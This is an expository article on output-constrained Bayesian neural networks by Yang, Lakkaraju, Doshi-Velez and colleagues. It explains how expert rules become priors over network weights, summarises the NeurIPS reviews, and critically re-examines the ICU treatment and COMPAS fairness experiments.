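# Output constraints as priors in Bayesian neural networks: the work of Yang, Lakkaraju, Doshi-Velez and colleagues

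## What problem were the authors trying to solve?

An output-constrained Bayesian neural network (OC-BNN) is a machine-learning model that combines training data with rules from a human expert. Each rule specifies which outputs are right or which are wrong for some range of inputs. The model also gives a measure of uncertainty with every prediction. Wanqian Yang, Lars Lorch, Moritz Graule, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Finale Doshi-Velez, working at Harvard University, described the method in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) and tested it on medical, criminal-justice and credit data. An OC-BNN is different from a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of probabilistic dependencies between named variables.

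A doctor in an intensive care unit has to decide which patients with low blood pressure need intravenous fluids or a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). The doctor knows that a patient with high lactate and low bicarbonate in the blood needs one or the other. If the hospital trains a neural network on old patient records to make this decision, but hardly any of the recorded patients had that combination, the network has almost no data from which to learn the rule, and its output for the next such patient may be close to arbitrary. *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2019), the workshop paper that came before the 2020 one, proposed stating the doctor's belief as a constraint on the model instead of adding made-up patients to the records.

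### What a Bayesian neural network computes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network in the 2020 medical experiment uses eight measurements, including age, urine output and lactate, to estimate the probability that a patient needs treatment. It has two hidden layers of 150 units each, giving it roughly 24,000 weights. Ordinary training searches for one setting of those weights that fits the records. Many other settings would fit about as well, but they can give different predictions for patients unlike any in the records.

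A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps all of these settings in play and gives each one a probability. Write w for a complete setting of the weights and D for the training data. Bayes' rule then reads

p(w | D) = p(w) · p(D | w) / p(D)

The first factor on the right, p(w), is the prior: the probability of w before any data come in. The likelihood, p(D | w), measures how well the network with weights w accounts for the recorded outcomes. Their product, divided by a constant, is the posterior p(w | D). To predict the outcome y for a new patient x, the BNN averages the predictions of all the networks, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

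p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

This average is the predictive distribution. Close to the training data, the weight settings with high posterior probability mostly give similar predictions, because the data have ruled out settings that do not fit. Far from the data, their predictions are not constrained in this way, so they should vary more and the predictive distribution should widen. This is useful in medicine. Helmholtz Munich's *Interview Building Reliable AI* describes a diagnostic system that reports low certainty about an unusual patient, because its training data held few similar cases, and leaves the decision to a clinician.

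In practice this widening often doesn't happen. In *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) trained a BNN on a wavy one-dimensional curve, with data only inside two bands of the input. The BNN was still overconfident outside those bands.

Nobody can compute the posterior of a network this size exactly, because p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Yang and colleagues therefore used three standard approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores the space of weights by simulating the motion of a physical particle, and over a long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is accurate but slow, and they used it only for toy problems. Stein variational gradient descent starts from a set of "particles", each a complete setting of the weights, and gradually shifts them until together they resemble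 the posterior. Bayes by Backprop gives every weight its own bell curve and tunes the centres and widths by gradient descent, which is fast enough for large datasets but tends to understate the uncertainty.

### Why the usual prior cannot hold the doctor's rule

Bayes' rule already has a slot for knowledge that does not come from the data, namely the prior. And in the doctor's case the prior matters a great deal. Suppose weight settings A and B fit the recorded patients equally well, but A gives "treat" for the high-lactate patient and B gives "do nothing". Their likelihoods are equal and cancel, which leaves

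p(A | D) / p(B | D) = p(A) / p(B)

However many ordinary patients the hospital adds, as long as A and B fit them equally well, only the prior separates the two.

The usual prior is an isotropic Gaussian, in which each weight independently follows a bell curve centred on zero with the same standard deviation σ. With this prior, the ratio becomes exp[(‖B‖² − ‖A‖²) / 2σ²], where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights in A, so the setting with the smaller weights counts for more. The full prediction sums over all settings, so it also depends on how many there are of each kind, but nothing in that sum reflects what the doctor knows about lactate. Researchers use this prior mainly because it makes the computation easy. Louizos, Schutte and colleagues (2019) make the same point about weight priors in general in *The Functional Neural Process*.

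The doctor cannot adjust the prior on the relevant weights, because no individual weight has a particular meaning. Hafner and colleagues point out that each variable in a small statistical model often has a clear meaning, whereas different settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A few such swaps may change the positions of thousands of weights without changing the function.

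A Gaussian prior on the weights also means different things in different networks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted BNNs of several sizes to the same 20 points from the curve y = x³. When they used Bayes by Backprop, which puts a prior on the weights, the predictions changed drastically with the size of the network.

The literature describes this as a gap between weight space, which contains all possible settings of the weights, and function space, which contains the input-output functions those settings produce. The prior is defined over weight space, but the doctor's knowledge, "for inputs like this, the output should be that", is about the function. Yang and colleagues set out to build a prior on the weights from statements like the doctor's.

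### What "interpretable" means in the title

In much of machine learning, an interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. The 2020 title instead uses "interpretable" to describe the constraint. A doctor can read, dispute and correct a rule such as "If lactate is high and bicarbonate is low, treat." But the network trained with it still has its 24,000 weights and is as opaque as before. Yang and colleagues concede something close to this in their broader impact statement, where they say that in a small network the constraint and the network's limited capacity may interact in ways the expert cannot see.

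The authors also claim that output constraints are "easily specified, even by domain experts without technical understanding of machine learning methods", and they imagine physicians or judges working alongside such a tool. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The authors thank a physician for discussions of the medical task, but they don't report having physicians write constraints unaided. Someone also has to turn "high lactate" into a number and decide how strongly the rule should weigh against the data, and the second decision is technical. It is safer to conclude that an expert can state and check the content of a rule, but an engineer still has to set it up.

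The two professors among the authors have both spoken elsewhere about experts and high-stakes models, though without mentioning OC-BNNs. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions*, Doshi-Velez gave an example of what data leave out. One hospital might test everyone who comes into the emergency room, while another tests only patients who worry the doctors, so a missing result at the second hospital is itself informative. Such meaning, Doshi-Velez said, "needs a human to help interpret". In a talk abstract on reinforcement learning for clinical decisions, Doshi-Velez argued that statistical checks alone cannot find many kinds of fault in a model, and proposed designing models for expert validation from the start. A readable constraint fits that proposal well. Doshi-Velez also asked in the Crimson interview how anyone can measure whether a model is "fair" when regulations require it to be.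 To express fairness as an output constraint, someone has to commit to one measurable answer before training begins.

The method fits Lakkaraju's stated concern less well. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Lakkaraju said that "the onus of a decision still lies with a human", and that a doctor or loan officer needs to know which factors produced a model's output to judge whether to override it. An OC-BNN gives a prediction and an uncertainty, but no list of factors. Lakkaraju also described language models whose explanations convince doctors but name features that can be changed without changing the answer. A constraint has one advantage over such an explanation, because it concerns the outputs themselves, so anyone with access to the model can feed in high-lactate patients and count how often it gives "treat".

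### What the alternatives in 2020 could express

Other researchers had seen the gap between priors on weights and beliefs about functions, and had found ways to put some such beliefs into a network, but not the kind the doctor has.

Hafner and colleagues proposed noise contrastive priors to reduce overconfidence. The method adds random noise to the training inputs to create points near the edge of the data, and penalises the network unless its predictions there match a wide bell curve. Hafner's group hypothesised that uncertainty at the edge carries over to everything beyond it, and their experiments support this. For the high-lactate patient, the method would replace a confident wrong answer with an uncertain one. That is an improvement, but the doctor knows the right answer, and a prior that only calls for uncertainty away from the data cannot express it.

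Sun and colleagues went further and worked directly with distributions over functions. Their functional BNNs take a prior over functions, such as smooth, periodic or piecewise linear ones, and training pulls the network's distribution over functions towards it. Because these distributions are hard to compare directly, the method compares them at finite sets of input points, some from the training data and some from the region where predictions will be needed. Yang and colleagues write that this approach, like the neural processes described below, cannot encode output constraints of the form they consider. That may be too strong. In their workshop paper a year earlier, they had called the functional BNN view "more general" and accordingly harder to optimise. The earlier assessment seems more accurate, since Sun and colleagues' method works even when the only thing one can do with a prior is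 draw sample functions from it. In principle, somebody could build a sampler whose functions all obey the lactate rule, but a doctor could not be expected to do this, and Sun and colleagues did not try it.

Neural processes get their prior from data. Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, train one network on many related datasets, so that it learns how the functions behind them tend to vary and can adapt to a new dataset from a few points. This works if the hospital has many similar prediction problems to learn from. If none of them contains the rare patients, the learned prior will not contain the rule, and the expert has no way to add it. Louizos and colleagues let the modeller state a belief, but it is about which data points should depend on one another, such as "patients with similar measurements should have related outcomes". In their basic model, predictions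 far from all the reference points fall back to a constant.

Researchers had also forced ordinary, non-Bayesian networks to be smooth or monotonic. A monotonic network's output never falls as some input rises, so the doctor could at least require that more lactate never makes treatment less likely. But these constraints apply to the whole function, and the doctor's rule concerns only one small region of the input space.

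The most similar method comes from Lorenzi and Filippone's *Constraining the Dynamics of Deep Probabilistic Models* (2018). It constrains a function and its derivatives with either an equation (such as the Lotka-Volterra differential equations for predators and prey) or an inequality (such as requiring a positive slope). The constraint is soft, so the method scores how well the function satisfies it at a set of input points and multiplies the ordinary likelihood of the data by that score. For a positive slope, the score at each point is 1 / (1 + exp(−ψ · slope)), which is near one when the function is rising steeply and near zero when it is falling steeply. The parameter ψ sets how sharply the score changes between the two. An OC-BNN also multiplies in a score for how well the function satisfies the constraint at sampled inputs.

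In their 2019 workshop paper, Yang and colleagues distinguished the OC-BNN from earlier work by Lorenzi and Filippone, who, they stressed, had used deep Gaussian processes (stacked layers of random functions) "rather than BNNs". They made the same point in a draft of the 2020 paper. In NeurIPS's published reviews of that paper (2020), Reviewer 3 objected that the deep Gaussian process, under Lorenzi and Filippone's approximation, is "exactly" a BNN with a particular nonlinearity, and added that extending it to classification would be relatively trivial. The reviewer was right about the mathematics, and Lorenzi and Filippone had themselves written that under their approximation the model "becomes a Bayesian Deep Neural Network".

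The final version of the 2020 paper drops the contrast and calls Lorenzi and Filippone's work the closest to its own. It claims novelty for a broader framework that covers classification and for experiments with larger, real datasets. Both differences are real. A rule about which class to predict in one region is awkward to write as a differential equation, and most of Lorenzi and Filippone's experiments used fewer than 50 observations, against about 405,000 in the 2020 paper's medical dataset. Still, the 2020 paper extends an existing idea. After reading the authors' reply, Reviewer 3 called the paper a solid but not outstanding contribution and kept a score of marginal acceptance.

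### From workshop paper to NeurIPS

The workshop paper appeared at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Long Beach. Its eight authors were all at Harvard, with Yang, Lorch and Graule as equal first authors and Doshi-Velez as last author. Lakkaraju was not yet involved. Yang and colleagues tested two applications. The first was treating low blood pressure, with a simpler rule than the later ones (if mean blood pressure is below 65, act). The second was predicting human arm movements, where the constraint excluded shoulder angles outside the range seen in recorded motions.

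Lakkaraju joined as an author for the 2020 paper, and four of the workshop authors, Srivatsan Srinivasan, Anirudh Suresh, Jiayu Yao and Melanie Pradier, were listed in the acknowledgements instead. Yang and colleagues replaced the arm movements with a fairness constraint on predictions of reoffending, using a task from an earlier paper that Lakkaraju had co-written, and a credit-scoring problem in which young borrowers are poorly represented in the data. They also added a formal definition of what it means for a BNN to satisfy a constraint, and a form of the prior that can be used for several datasets. They presented the work on 10 December 2020 in a spotlight talk at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

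## How does a rule become a prior over a network's weights?

Yang and colleagues first write the doctor's rule in a form that a program can check. They define an output constraint by a set of inputs C_x, a set of outputs C_y(x) for each input x in C_x, and a symbol, which is ∈ if the output must lie in C_y(x) and ∉ if it must not. For the doctor's rule, C_x is the constrained region, which contains every patient whose lactate is above one threshold and whose bicarbonate is below another. C_y(x) contains only "treat", and the symbol is ∈.

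A constraint is positive if it uses ∈ and negative if it uses ∉. When there are only two outcomes, the difference is just wording, since "treat" and "never do nothing" mean the same thing. It matters more for numerical outputs, where "the shoulder angle is 40 degrees" fixes the prediction, while "the shoulder angle is never above 180 degrees" only removes some impossible values. In their workshop paper, Yang and colleagues describe negative constraints on numerical outputs as weakly informative and positive ones as usually strongly informative. A constraint can also be global, meaning it covers every possible input. One of their toy examples requires x · y ≥ 0 everywhere, so the output can never have the opposite sign to the input.

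### What it means for a BNN to satisfy a rule

Because a BNN gives a distribution over outputs, the definition needs a threshold. A BNN ε-satisfies a constraint if, for every input x in C_x,

∫ I[y obeys the constraint at x] · p(y | x) dy ≥ 1 − ε

The indicator I[…] equals one for outputs that obey the rule and zero for the rest, so the integral is the predictive probability that an output obeys the rule. With ε = 0.05, every patient in the constrained region must get at least a 95% probability of "treat". A BNN fails if it gives 99% to most of them but 60% to one. A constraint is hard if ε = 0 and soft otherwise. The definition uses the prior predictive distribution, but the same check works on a trained network with the posterior in place of the prior.

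In the method of Yang and colleagues, an engineer chooses the strength of a scoring function, trains the network, and then measures on test patients how well the rule holds. The engineer can't set ε to 0.05 before training, because ε "is not a parameter of our prior", as Yang and colleagues state in the published version. There was therefore no value to report when Reviewer 3, in the paper's NeurIPS reviews, asked what value of ε lay behind the figures and wanted to see results for several values.

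A probabilistic constraint expresses a belief about probabilities themselves, so it replaces the set C_y(x) with a target distribution 𝒟_y(x). The BNN ε-satisfies the constraint if the divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between its predictive distribution and the target is at most ε at every input in C_x. Reviewer 1 pointed out that this ε is a different quantity from the ε used with C_y(x), since a divergence can be larger than one. The published paper still uses the same symbol and range for both.

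Their toy example of a probabilistic constraint is about hiring. The made-up historical data hire members of a protected group only if their skill is at least 0.8, and everyone else from 0.2 upwards. The constraint is demographic parity, which requires the same probability of a positive decision in both groups:

p(Y = 1 | protected) = p(Y = 1 | not protected)

The OC-BNN learned to satisfy parity even though the data conflicted with it. But parity only requires two rates to be equal, while the definition requires a target distribution at each input. Many targets would give equal rates, so someone has to choose one.

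### The conditional prior

The definitions set a goal for the BNN as a whole. To reach it, the conditional prior scores each possible setting of the weights by how well that one network obeys the rule. It works like this:

1. Start from the ordinary Gaussian prior p(w).
2. Before training begins, draw T inputs x₁, …, x_T from the constrained region, for example uniformly.
3. For a given setting of the weights w, run the network on each of these inputs to get the outputs f(x₁; w), …, f(x_T; w).
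4. Score each output with a function s that is high for outputs that obey the rule and low for outputs that break it.
5. Multiply the T scores together, and multiply the result by p(w).

In symbols, the new prior is

p_C(w) ∝ p(w) · s(f(x₁; w)) · s(f(x₂; w)) · … · s(f(x_T; w))

Any inference method that works with p(w) also works with p_C(w). The methods described earlier use the logarithm of the prior or its slope, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum of log p(w) and the logarithms of the T scores. These methods don't need the constant that normalizes p_C(w), because it is the same for every w and drops out. In the workshop paper, Yang and colleagues note that the extra terms make the prior steeper, so Hamiltonian Monte Carlo usually works better with smaller steps.

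If the expert has several rules, Yang and colleagues treat them as independent and multiply the prior by a score for each rule. The method needs more computation as the number of input variables and the size of the constrained region grow, because covering a larger space takes more samples. A rule can only shape the function at the sampled inputs and at inputs close enough for the network's smoothness to extend the effect to them.

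Yang and colleagues derive this product less directly. They define the constraint as a stochastic process, a collection of random outputs, one for each input in C_x. They then use a theorem of Kolmogorov's to show that the scores for all finite sets of inputs belong to one distribution over functions. Because the outputs at different inputs are independent in this process, a function drawn from it alone would jump randomly from one input to the next, so the smoothness of the curves in the paper's figures comes from the network.

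The authors treat the finite product as an estimate of the score over the whole region, but every additional input multiplies in another factor, so doubling T roughly doubles the gap between the log scores of two networks. The number of samples therefore determines how strongly the rule weighs against the data, as well as how well the samples cover the region. The workshop paper's score for negative constraints avoids this by averaging over the sampled inputs.

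### The doctor's rule as imaginary patients

For rules about classes, such as "treat" and "do nothing", the score is a Dirichlet density. The Dirichlet is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one, with one parameter per class. Yang and colleagues give each allowed class the parameter γ and each forbidden class the smaller parameter γ(1 − c), where γ is at least 1 and c lies between 0 and 1. In the medical experiment, the parameters are 40 for "action" and 2 for "no action", so γ = 40 and c = 0.95.

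The paper doesn't work through what these numbers imply, but the arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability of action that a network gives for one sampled patient. A Dirichlet density raises each probability to the power of its parameter minus one, so

s(p) ∝ p³⁹ · (1 − p)

For a single sampled patient, a network with p = 0.9 scores 0.9³⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.0016, and a network with p = 0.5 scores 0.5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. The first score is about 1.8 billion times the second.

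The expression p³⁹(1 − p) is the likelihood of 40 patients with identical measurements, of whom 39 received treatment and one did not. So the conditional prior has exactly the same effect as adding 40 such imaginary patients at each sampled input and training an ordinary BNN on the enlarged dataset. With 50 sampled inputs, the dataset gains 2,000 imaginary patients.

Because one imaginary patient in every 40 is untreated, the score peaks at p = 39/40 = 0.975 and then falls. These settings therefore favour networks that are nearly certain over those that are completely certain, and a network with p = 0.999 scores lower than one with p = 0.9. The workshop paper's medical experiment used 10 for the allowed class and 0.01 for the forbidden one, which gives p⁹ / (1 − p)^0.99. This score rises without limit as p approaches one, and it cannot be interpreted in terms of imaginary patients because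 the number of untreated patients would be −0.99.

A score of this kind treats every patient in the region alike. Raj, Cui and colleagues at Aalto University noticed the same effect in a related setting. In *Incorporating functional summary information in Bayesian neural networks* (2022), they wanted to specify in advance how confident a network's predictions should be across a whole dataset. They found that scoring the prediction for each input separately can make all the predictions crowd around the score's peak, so they scored the overall spread of predictions instead. The crowding does little harm when the rule is to treat everyone in the region. It would matter if a doctor wanted the probability of treatment to rise with the severity of the case, because 0.975 scores best both for a patient just over the thresholds and for one far beyond them.

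### Rules about numbers

When the output is a number and the expert knows roughly what it should be, the score is a bell curve centred on that value, with a standard deviation σ_C that controls how strict the constraint is. If several values are acceptable, the score is a weighted sum of bell curves, one for each value, with weights that sum to one. In the workshop paper, Yang and colleagues tested this by allowing the function to follow either of two cubic curves for inputs between −1 and 1, with equal weights and σ_C set to 0.5. Some of the sampled networks followed one curve and some followed the other.

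Negative constraints need a different score, because an expert who rules out some values has no preference among the rest. The expert describes the forbidden outputs by inequalities g₁(x, y) ≤ 0, …, g_l(x, y) ≤ 0, and an output is forbidden if all of them hold. Yang and colleagues then use

s(y) ∝ exp{ −γ · σ(g₁(x, y)) · … · σ(g_l(x, y)) }

Here σ is a smooth switch that is close to one when its inequality clearly holds and close to zero when it clearly fails. If all the switches are on, the output is forbidden and the score falls to about exp(−γ). If any switch is off, the product is near zero and the score stays near its maximum. The switch has the formula

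σ(z) = ¼ · (tanh(−τ₀z) + 1) · (tanh(−τ₁z) + 1)

The workshop paper sets τ₀ = 15 and τ₁ = 2. The large τ₀ makes the switch turn off sharply on the permitted side of the boundary, while the small τ₁ keeps a gentle slope on the forbidden side. Gradient-based training can use that slope to move the network's outputs out of the forbidden region. A simple on-off switch would be flat on both sides of the boundary, so it would provide no gradient for training to use.

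The paper's main illustration has a single input and a single output. For inputs between −0.3 and 0.3, the output may not be 2.5 or less, and may not be 3 or more, which leaves a gap half a unit high. The product formula on its own can't express this. It only penalises outputs for which all the inequalities hold at once, and no number is both below 2.5 and above 3, so the penalty would be close to zero everywhere. The workshop paper has the missing piece, a sum over separate forbidden ranges:

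penalty = γ · [σ(y − 2.5) + σ(3 − y)]

Treating the two ranges as independent constraints and multiplying their scores gives the same result. With the workshop settings, the penalty is about 0.0003γ for an output of 2.75, in the middle of the gap, and about 0.73γ for an output of 2.25. A large γ turns this difference into a very strong preference for the gap.

The network for this example has one hidden layer of ten units. Its predictions spread widely at every input under the ordinary prior, but under the conditional prior the spread narrows smoothly as the input approaches the constrained region, until it fits inside the gap. After training, the OC-BNN's predictions still pass close to all the data points, and its uncertainty matches the baseline BNN's everywhere except near the region. This match matters because a prior that made the network confident everywhere would defeat the purpose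 of using a BNN.

The example shows that the network satisfies the rule, but not whether its predictions are accurate. In the workshop version, the training points come from the curve y = −x⁴ + 3x² + 1, which lies between 1 and about 1.3 in the constrained region. The rule therefore forces the predictions away from the curve that generated the data. If an expert supplied a rule that was wrong in this way, the network would make confident but incorrect predictions in that region.

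In another example, the forbidden region is a box covering outputs from 1 to 2.5 for inputs from −1 to 1, with room above and below. Of the 50 networks used to represent the posterior, some pass above the box and some below. Both routes appear, though the rule specifies neither, because the score rules out paths through the box and treats all others equally.

### The amortised prior

The conditional prior adds work to every training run, because each step has to run the network on the T sampled inputs as well as on the data. If ten hospitals apply the same rule to ten datasets, they repeat this extra work ten times. The amortised prior does the work once, before any of the training runs.

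Yang and colleagues choose a family of distributions over the weights, q_λ(w), where λ stands for adjustable numbers such as the centre and width of a bell curve for each weight. They then search for the λ that makes the BNN obey the rule with the highest probability:

λ* = argmax over λ of ∫ I[y obeys the constraint at x] · p_λ(y | x) dy

This is the left-hand side of the definition of ε-satisfaction, so the method optimises the stated goal directly instead of scoring networks one at a time. For a probabilistic constraint, the method minimises the divergence from the target distribution. Since the goal covers every x in the region, the optimiser uses a changing random sample of inputs.

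The term p_λ(y | x) is difficult to compute because it averages over all settings of the weights and has no exact formula. Yang and colleagues replace it with well-known closed-form approximations, which exist for regression and for classification into two classes. The textbook version for regression treats the network as linear in its weights near their average values. If the weights follow bell curves, the output then does too, with mean m and standard deviation v, and the probability that it lands between 2.5 and 3 is the area under its curve in that range. For m = 2.75 and v = 0.25, the area is about 68%. Reducing v to 0.1 raises it to almost 99%. The optimiser can use the slope of this area to adjust λ step by step.

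The result depends on the rule and the network's design but not on any dataset, so the ten hospitals can each start from the same q_λ*(w) and train on their own records. However, it is an approximation, and the chosen family of distributions may be too simple for the rule. One bell curve per weight represents "above the box or below it" poorly. The objective also does not reward uncertainty. In the example with the gap, shrinking v always improves the objective once the mean is inside, so long optimisation could produce a prior with very little spread. Yang and colleagues tried the amortised prior on the rule x · y ≥ 0, and after training the predictions narrowed to fit the rule, most clearly near x = 0.

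### Is it more than a soft likelihood?

The reviewers of the paper by Yang and colleagues disagreed about how much of this was new. Reviewer 2 described the conditional prior as "wrapped with many jargons from measure theory" when its main idea was to "simply introduce some soft data likelihood", and called both priors regularisation, a common way to push a model towards existing knowledge. Reviewer 1 lost track of the mathematics where the prior is derived and asked for a plain listing of the algorithm.

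The imaginary patients show that Reviewer 2 was right about the medical rule. Adding 40 rows to the training data for each sampled input would give the same posterior, without a stochastic process or a new prior. Two years earlier, Lorenzi and Filippone had acknowledged the same point about their own constraint score by calling it "likelihood-based".

The authors replied that they had included the formal machinery to make the definition principled, and conceded that a more intuitive explanation might have been enough. They also argued that the behaviour of such priors could not be assumed, since a penalty at a few sampled points might have produced jagged functions or false confidence far from the region. Their experiments showed neither. Reviewer 1 was less sure, because in a toy problem with three classes, the network predicted the required class well outside the rectangle that the rule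 covered, and the reviewer thought the baseline's fit was arguably better. The authors blamed the network's small size and the sampling.

The experiments compare the OC-BNN only with a BNN that has no rule, so they cannot settle the question of novelty. Reviewer 1 called the lack of comparison with other constraint methods a major drawback but still raised the score to 7 after the reply. Reviewer 2 left the score unchanged, but found the work useful and preferred the definition of a constraint to the algorithms. The area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews, sided with Yang and colleagues: "I am definitely persuaded by the novelty and utility of your approach."

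The general framework can express rules that measurements from imaginary patients can't. One is a negative constraint, such as "anything except 1 to 2.5". Its score only pushes the function away from the forbidden values, while every imaginary measurement pulls the function towards some value. Another is a sum of several bell curves, which lets the function follow any one of several values without averaging them.

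A Bayesian prior can also legitimately be built with a likelihood. Raj and colleagues build their method this way because a prior on the weights already implies a prior on the outputs, and the same quantity can't have two priors. The consistent way to add a second belief is to treat it as an observation and update on it. The updated distribution then serves as an informative prior for the real data. On this account, Reviewer 2's "soft data likelihood" and the authors' "prior" refer to the same factor in Bayes' rule.

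The count of imaginary patients also helps the doctor, who has no way to judge whether γ = 40 and c = 0.95 are sensible. The doctor can decide whether the rule deserves as much weight as 2,000 patients, 1,950 of them treated, and can compare the 2,000 with the number of real patients the hospital has recorded in the region.

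## What did the experiments on medical, criminal-justice and credit data show?

For the 2020 medical experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately chose rules about kinds of patients outside the range of the training data, so it tests what the rules add where the data give little or no guidance. In the criminal-justice experiment, by contrast, the constraint contradicts the training data.

### Treating low blood pressure

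The medical records come from MIMIC-III, a research database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. For each record, the network predicts whether the staff gave intravenous fluids or a vasopressor. Besides the rule about high lactate and low bicarbonate (signs that the tissues are getting too little blood), the OC-BNN had a second rule, which was to predict treatment when creatinine and blood urea nitrogen are high and urine output is low (signs of failing kidneys).

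Yang and colleagues measured how often each network's predictions violated the constraints by sampling 5,000 points from the constrained region and counting predictions of "no action", meaning no treatment. The violation fraction was 0.783 for the baseline BNN and 0.136 for the OC-BNN.

The OC-BNN still broke a rule at about 680 of the 5,000 points. If a network predicts whichever class is more probable, "treat" had a probability of at most 50% at each of those points. Because ε-satisfaction must hold at every point in the region, the trained OC-BNN meets the definition only for ε of at least 0.5.

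On 69,000 test records, accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.706, while the F1 score rose from 0.222 to 0.290. F1 measures how well a model finds the members of one class, here the treated patients, without raising too many false alarms:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + number of wrong predictions)

Yang and colleagues describe the OC-BNN as keeping "equally high accuracy", but it made about 2,200 more wrong predictions than the baseline. Solving the formula for TP, the number of treated patients for whom the model predicts treatment, shows that the OC-BNN correctly identified about 1,600 more treated cases and raised about 3,800 more false alarms.

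Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how the harm of unnecessary fluids compares with the harm of missed treatment. Neither the labels nor the violation fraction is enough to judge this. The labels record what the staff did, so some of the "false alarms" may be patients the staff should have treated, and the violation fraction only measures agreement with the rules. Comparing the predictions with what happened to real patients in the constrained region would be more informative, but the authors give no separate accuracy for those patients.

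### A simpler rule, with and without real patients

In their 2019 workshop paper, Yang and colleagues tested a simpler rule on the same database, which was to treat when mean blood pressure is below 65. They trained the networks once on all 298,000 records and once on the 125,000 that the rule did not cover.

With those records removed, the violation fraction on test patients fell from 0.117 for the baseline to 0.039 for the OC-BNN. With the records kept, it fell only from 0.132 to 0.126. Test accuracy barely changed, going from 0.647 to 0.649 with the records removed and from 0.660 to 0.665 with them kept. These figures assume that the column headings in the workshop table are swapped, as they appear to be. The "unfiltered" column has no violation figure for the training data, which makes sense only if no training patients were left in the region, and the text also links the large improvement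 to removing the records.

Yang and colleagues say this is how a Bayesian model should behave, since enough data will outweigh any prior that doesn't completely rule out what the data show. Here the constrained region contained about 173,000 real records. A rule of this kind therefore helps a hospital mainly with types of patients it has rarely seen. If its staff have often departed from the rule with common types of patients, the network will mostly learn to do what they did.

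The benefit also depends on how often the baseline breaks the rule. In the 2019 experiment, it did so for only 12% of test patients in the region, even without training data there, compared with 78% of sampled points in the 2020 experiment. One likely reason is that a network can learn from patients with pressures above 65 that lower pressure makes treatment more likely, and extend that trend to lower pressures. The 2019 dataset was also balanced between treated and untreated cases, which would make "treat" a more common prediction.

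### Predicting who is "high-risk"

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The second experiment used data from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The journalists found that among people with no new arrest within two years, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants. Some criminal-justice researchers disputed that this showed bias in COMPAS.

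Yang and colleagues trained networks on 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one high-risk. They added a constraint that, for all possible inputs, the probability of "high-risk" should be one for a defendant with a recorded new arrest within two years and zero for everyone else. They used the amortised prior and ran the experiment with and without race as an input.

| Model | Share of African American defendants rated high-risk | Share of other defendants rated high-risk | Accuracy | F1 score |
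|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with race | 0.355 | 0.108 | 0.837 | 0.611 |
| OC-BNN, with race | 0.335 | 0.306 | 0.708 | 0.424 |
| Baseline, without race | 0.309 | 0.123 | 0.835 | 0.590 |
| OC-BNN, without race | 0.203 | 0.156 | 0.734 | 0.274 |

Removing race from the baseline's inputs only narrowed the gap between the groups from 25 to 19 percentage points, so the other inputs must carry much of the same information. The constraint narrowed it to 3 points with race as an input and 5 without it.

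The authors conclude that OC-BNNs "strictly enforce a fairness constraint", but the table doesn't support this. With race as an input, the OC-BNN labelled about 60 fewer African American defendants high-risk than the baseline did, and about 590 more defendants who were not African American. About nine-tenths of the reduction in the gap between the two groups' high-risk rates came from labelling more of the second group high-risk. Without race as an input, most of the reduction came from labelling fewer African American defendants high-risk. Either change can equalize the rates, but which one occurs matters a great deal to the people a court might detain.

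The constraint also does not require equal rates. In ProPublica's somewhat larger sample of 7,214 people, 1,901 of 3,696 black defendants (51%) had a new arrest within two years, compared with 1,350 of the 3,518 others (38%). A network that satisfied the constraint perfectly would reproduce that 13-point gap. The OC-BNN's much smaller gap suggests that it did not satisfy the constraint closely.

Of the 6,172 defendants, 2,809 had a recorded new arrest, but the OC-BNN with race rated only about 1,980 people high-risk, and the version without race only about 1,110. Even if every high-risk prediction was correct, the network with race missed at least 830 people for whom the constraint required that prediction, and the one without race missed at least 1,700.

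The simulated hiring example relies on a similar assumption. Yang and colleagues set the target probability of hiring equal to an applicant's skill, regardless of group. This treats equally skilled applicants alike, but it gives the two groups equal hiring rates only if their average skill is the same. The two groups of defendants have different average rates of recorded reoffending, so the same kind of target can't give them equal rates.

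The constraint matches ProPublica's complaint more closely than it matches the measure in the table. A network that labeled "high-risk" everyone who was later arrested, and nobody else, would make neither kind of error for any group. Yang and colleagues could have tested the constraint directly by reporting how often each group received each kind of wrong prediction.

Even a network that passed such a test would be of no use to a judge, because the constraint's target depends on whether the defendant was arrested in the two years after the score. The network requires this information, which a judge can't have at the time of the decision. The authors describe the variable as the defendant's "actual criminal history", but it records later events. They also evaluated the networks on the training data, citing the dataset's small size and imbalance, so the results are weak evidence of how the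 networks would perform on new defendants.

The reoffending records also have problems. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica mistakenly did not apply its two-year cutoff to people who reoffended, so the dataset contains too many of them. The records also count arrests, which depend on policing as well as on what people do. A constraint meant to correct one bias may therefore introduce another.

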